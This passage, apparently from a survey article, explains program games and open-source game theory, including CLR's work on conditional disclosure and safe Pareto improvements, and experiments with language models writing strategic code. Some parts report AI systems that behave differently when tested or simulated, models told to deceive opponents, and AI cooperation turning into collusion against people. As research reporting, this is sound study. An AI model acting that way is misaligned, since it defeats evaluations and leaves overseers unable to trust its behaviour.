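5. But t was the last step for which pirate 1 had such a chance, so cooperation cannot be an equilibrium.

Researchers do not yet know exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness. The proof gives a condition that every equilibrium must meet, but Cooper and colleagues do not know whether programs exist for every outcome that meets it. In two-player games, a broad class of efficient outcomes meets the condition. Cooper and colleagues sketched a program that takes several independent samples of each opponent's behaviour and conjectured what it could achieve, but did not prove the conjecture.

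### Private information

All these results assume that the players know each other's payoffs. In practice, players often have private information, which is another standard explanation for why rational parties go to war. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) extended program equilibrium to this case while working at CLR.

In their example, two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and they go to war if country 2 rejects it. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak, but country 1 does not. To illustrate, suppose a strong country 2 would win 70% of the time, a weak one would win 30% of the time, and war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 to country 2 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1 could always avoid war by offering 0.6. But if it thinks the chance that country 2 is strong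 is less than 2/3, it does better by offering 0.2 and risking war.

If country 2 is strong, war gives country 1 only 0.2, and both countries would prefer a peaceful split of 0.3 and 0.7. Country 2 could invite inspectors to verify its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Country 2 therefore keeps its strength secret, and the countries go to war.

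DiGiovanni and Clifton let players disclose information on condition that the others commit to using it in an agreed way. Each player submits a device that determines what to disclose and how to act, depending on the other players' devices. Country 2's device could admit the inspectors only if country 1's device offered an acceptable split and ruled out the attack. If all the devices match the agreed set, everyone discloses their information and plays their part. If one player submits a different device, the others share their information only among themselves and punish that player.

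Under DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that the players can reach and that give each player at least what they could expect under the worst punishment, knowing their own information but not the others'. The theorem covers every efficient outcome, meaning one that no player could improve on without making another worse off. An earlier theorem by Forges also required that no player could gain by lying about their information. DiGiovanni and Clifton could drop this requirement because disclosure in their model is verifiable, so players can withhold information but cannot fake it.

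These devices recognise each other by identity, so they are as fragile as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also built a program based on εGroundedFairBot. It runs the other programs to check whether they disclose their information and act as agreed, and usually does so itself only if they all do. With a small probability, it discloses or cooperates without requiring the others to cooperate first, which prevents an endless chain of simulations.

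To make all the simulations stop together, the programs use a shared random device that can detect how deeply each call is nested. The device draws one random number for each level and gives it to every program at that level, along with the number for the next level down. It does not reveal the level, because a program that could detect that it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Cooper and colleagues point out that this device solves a problem that their own programs handle by passing on shortened random sequences. DiGiovanni and Clifton also assume that programs can access the exact probabilities with which their opponents randomise, whereas Cooper and colleagues' programs receive only one sampled action at a time.

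The result is an approximate equilibrium, because a player can sometimes exploit the others when they cooperate without a full check. The gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 0.01 and 23% when ε is 0.1. The program also occasionally punishes a player who would have cooperated, because it has to cut some simulations short to guarantee that it halts.

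Sharing source code could also reveal a player's private information, because the code may contain it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for a player's strategy separate from the code that holds its private information. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only the agreed disclosures and actions. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

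## What the theory says about cooperation between AI systems

Program games assume that each player can read the other's program and that this program is the one that will act. For two AI systems to meet these conditions, each developer would have to release its system's code and learned weights, or at least let the other side run the system. The other side would also need some assurance that the developer won't later swap in a different system.

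In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld called program games "quite a literal direct model" of how AI systems from different developers could interact. For example, a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to donate to other charities could publish the system's source code. People have no real equivalent, since nobody can run another person's brain. The theory would not apply if the charity chose to disclose nothing about its system. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) suggest in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that the theory could also inform cases outside AI, such as countries passing climate laws whose terms depend on other countries' laws.

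*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on how widely the theory applies, noting that full transparency is rare in the real world. Full transparency also suits neural networks badly, because at least one network would have to take as input a network at least as large as itself, and most successful models are far larger than their inputs. The researchers knew of no project that had trained general-purpose models to play under full transparency.

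Players also need assurance about which system will act. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that programs that don't randomise can then sustain only the equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a system without seeing inside it has this weakness, because a developer could submit a system that cooperates on the test inputs and defects on all others. Such tests deter defection only if the system cannot tell them from the real interaction.

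### Incompatible commitments

Perfect transparency would not settle which equilibrium the players end up in. In CLR's 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both might lock in their demands before either sees the other's, and the demands would add up to 120%.

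Each AI could instead commit to lowering its demand if the two demands are incompatible. But an opponent that sees this commitment can exploit it by demanding more, so each AI may still prefer an unconditional demand.

DiGiovanni and his co-authors at CLR study this problem in a small bargaining game. Two people ask their AI assistants to arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot:

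| What the assistants choose | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each player expects the other's program to propose the slot its player prefers, but to accept the other slot against a program that always chooses the same one. Each player's best response is then a program that always chooses their own preferred slot. If both submit one, the first chooses slot 1, the second chooses slot 2, and both players get 0. Assuming a Nash equilibrium would rule out such mistaken expectations, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume only that players do the best they can given their beliefs.

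### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents play that leaves every one of them at least as well off, whatever they would have done by default. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for players who delegate a game to others. For example, two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would. They avoid the damage from fighting without agreeing on a fair division.

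In a program game, a safe Pareto improvement is a function f that turns each pair of programs p into a new pair f(p) such that no player's payoff is ever lower under f(p) than under p, and at least one player's payoff is higher for some p.

DiGiovanni and colleagues construct such a function from programs that renegotiate. Each player keeps the program they would have submitted anyway, as a default, and adds a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones for both players. The combined program works as follows:

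1. Check whether the opponent's program also renegotiates. If it does not, play the default program against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' rules to that outcome.
4. If the rules give the same result, play the corresponding action. Otherwise, play the action from step 2.

In the scheduling game, suppose the defaults are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", which would lead to no meeting. If both rules replace a failed meeting with slot 3, both programs choose slot 3 and each player gets 1 instead of 0, while the defaults remain as demanding as before.

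If opponents don't punish renegotiation, a player who renegotiates does at least as well as with the default program. The payoff is the same when the opponent's program does not renegotiate or its rule gives a different result, and at least as high when the rules agree. From this, DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players will always be willing to renegotiate if they are certain that opponents won't punish them for it and they choose to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff. They consider punishment implausible because a renegotiating program treats an opponent that won't renegotiate exactly as its default would.

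### The payoff that renegotiation guarantees

The players could still disagree about the rule. If one rule replaces a failed meeting with slot 1 and the other replaces it with slot 2, the original bargaining problem returns.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program list several outcomes it would accept. The list can depend on the opponent's program. If the two lists overlap, a fixed rule selects a shared outcome such that no other shared outcome is better for both players. Otherwise, the default outcome stands.

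Under further assumptions about beliefs, this guarantees each player at least the payoff from their least favourite efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and any lottery between them. Of these, player 1 likes slot 2 least and player 2 likes slot 1 least, and each would get a payoff of 1 from that slot. So each player is guaranteed at least 1, which is what they get from slot 3.

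Player 1 can safely accept slot 3 because it gives player 2 no more than player 2 would get by giving in completely and meeting at slot 1. Player 2 therefore gains no reason to bargain harder, and the same argument applies with the players swapped. The lists need to be conditional because always including slot 3 could leave player 1 worse off. If the overlap already contained something player 1 preferred to slot 3, the selection rule might choose slot 3 instead. Player 1 can avoid this by listing slot 3 only against opponents where it would help.

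The argument does not extend to better compromises. A coin flip between slots 1 and 2 would give each player 2 on average. But if player 1 agreed to the coin flip, player 2 would have a reason to remove slot 1 from their list, since they would get 2 on average from the coin flip and only 1 from slot 1. Player 1 could then lose the chance of getting 3.

More rounds of renegotiation may not help. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players may end up with only slightly more than the guaranteed payoffs, even if both gain in every round. This can happen if each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the end and so concedes very little in the meantime.

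### CLR's 2026 agenda

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers could rule these out by mistake. One form of safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal, a new goal that an AI adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the AI originally cared about. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could avoid this by letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it cannot reach any humans.

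Safe Pareto improvements could also encourage players to demand more, because they make conflict less harmful. Opponents who expect this may refuse to take part. One solution is to require an AI to make the same demand whether or not its opponent takes part. A different requirement is that the AI demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the opponent would not take part. An AI that demands 60% in both cases meets the first requirement, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% with that advance knowledge. Researchers have not settled whether the second requirement is necessary.

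CLR also wants to relax the assumptions behind the guarantee. The published results assume that players commit independently and can verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. They also depend on what players believe about opponents who refuse to renegotiate.

The algorithm also needs work. DiGiovanni says it offers the guaranteed outcome to any opponent using the same general type of program, however aggressively that opponent bargains. The opponent therefore has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional appears to solve this problem, but CLR has not yet formally confirmed this.

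CLR also plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and to explain to AI companies how to keep safe Pareto improvements possible. It is developing a benchmark to find out how reliably AI systems can do each part of the research. In CLR's experience so far, models have mostly been poor at conceptual reasoning about the subject.

### Experiments with language models

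Language models can read and write code, so researchers can now test how AI systems behave in program games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models understand strategic code. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct, and still got 84.2% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models were less accurate on strategies that used random numbers. Newer models have since surpassed all 12.

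This test covers only part of what a program game requires. The strategies react to an opponent's past moves, not its source code, and the models only had to predict their behaviour against one very simple opponent.

In the second experiment, copies of the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program could read the opponent's current code while it ran. After each match, both models saw the other's program and wrote a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times, with ten matches per run. They gave the models one of three instructions:

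- maximise your own score;
- maximise your score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving the opponent;
- maximise your score, using deception where it helps.

The models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and get 1 point for each coin they collect. If a player takes a coin of the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

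The deceptive and purely self-interested models exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested type always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix.

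The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. These strategies need only the opponent's past moves, which were available because each match lasted ten rounds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether models would cooperate in a one-shot game, where they would have to rely on the code.

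Glass (2026) tested one-shot decisions in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, using strategies written in ordinary prose. One player sees the other player's strategy, then decides whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all. A language model reads both strategies and works out the decision. Glass ran a tournament with nine strategies, and each played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

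Mirror, which shares only with strategies that would share with it, won with a score of 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. For each of these two unconditional strategies, another strategy in the tournament did at least as well against every opponent and better against some. The results depended little on which model acted as judge. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original 81 decisions, and two other models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them.

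When Mirror plays itself, the rule "share if the other would share" allows either both players to share or both to take. DUPOC resolves this kind of circularity through Löb's theorem, and εGroundedFairBot does so by occasionally cooperating unconditionally. In Glass's tournament, the judge simply chose sharing. Cooperation between two Mirrors therefore depends on the judge as well as the strategies.

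Two strategies meant to support cooperation took from each other. Cooperation coalition takes from players who share with everyone, because their generosity rewards selfish players. Chivalry treats each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares, so it takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in return.

### Seeing only how similar the other agent is

Agents may be able to cooperate with much less information than full source code. In the model of Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, each agent sees only a number that measures how different the two agents are. A mediator could provide this number, or the agents might know that their developers used the same code base.

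In a simple version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no higher than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the agents always cooperate and each player gets a payoff of 3.

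Suppose one player lowers their threshold to 0.9, which creates a gap of 0.1. Their agent now defects whenever its random number is above 0.8, or 20% of the time. The other agent defects whenever its number is above 0.9, or 10% of the time. The player gains 1 point whenever their own agent defects but loses 3 points whenever the other agent does, so their average payoff falls to 2.9. Any other change also lowers it, so the pair of thresholds is an equilibrium.

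Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved a folk theorem for this setting. For any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff, some measure of difference sustains it in equilibrium. A natural measure usually sustains far fewer outcomes, which makes it easier for players to settle on one. For a class of symmetric games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, they proved that if the measure meets certain conditions, there is only one efficient equilibrium, and it gives both players the same payoff. Bad equilibria can remain, such as the one in the threshold example where both players choose a threshold of 0 and always defect.

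Learning to cooperate was harder. When the researchers started with random neural networks and trained each in turn to do as well as possible against the other, the networks usually ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

### Machine-checked proofs and partial transparency

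Duclaux and colleagues translated the theory of proof-based programs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months, working from definitions and statements the researchers had designed.

The project also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues had left this as an open problem. For the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, the argument is short:

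1. The proof system treats "cooperate" and "defect" as interchangeable labels. Swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping the labels in DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, and vice versa.
3. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions against each other.
4. DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

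DUPOC gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0, whatever limit they share on the length of their proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues then studied programs that have only partial information about their opponents. They treat transparency as something a designer can control, because cooperation between AI systems can also be collusion against people's interests. Their experiment used eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Each program receives a probability for every possible opponent. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would normally cooperate with reaches a set level of caution.

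Transparency ranges from 0, where a program learns nothing about which opponent it faces, to 1, where it knows exactly which one it faces. The researchers used two kinds of partial information: one makes programs with similar behaviour hard to tell apart, and the other does the same for programs with similar code.

Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With behavioural information and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural information and 0.07 for information about the code. Programs that required certainty before cooperating needed full transparency.

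The exceptions were a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations with behavioural information kept cycling between different mixes of programs. Some results also depend on an unsolved question about proof length. Some programs cooperate only because their own search for a proof fails. To cooperate with one of these, DUPOC has to prove that the search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within DUPOC's limit. The main results assume it cannot. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to have a similar effect on advanced language models, but they have tested it only on these small programs.
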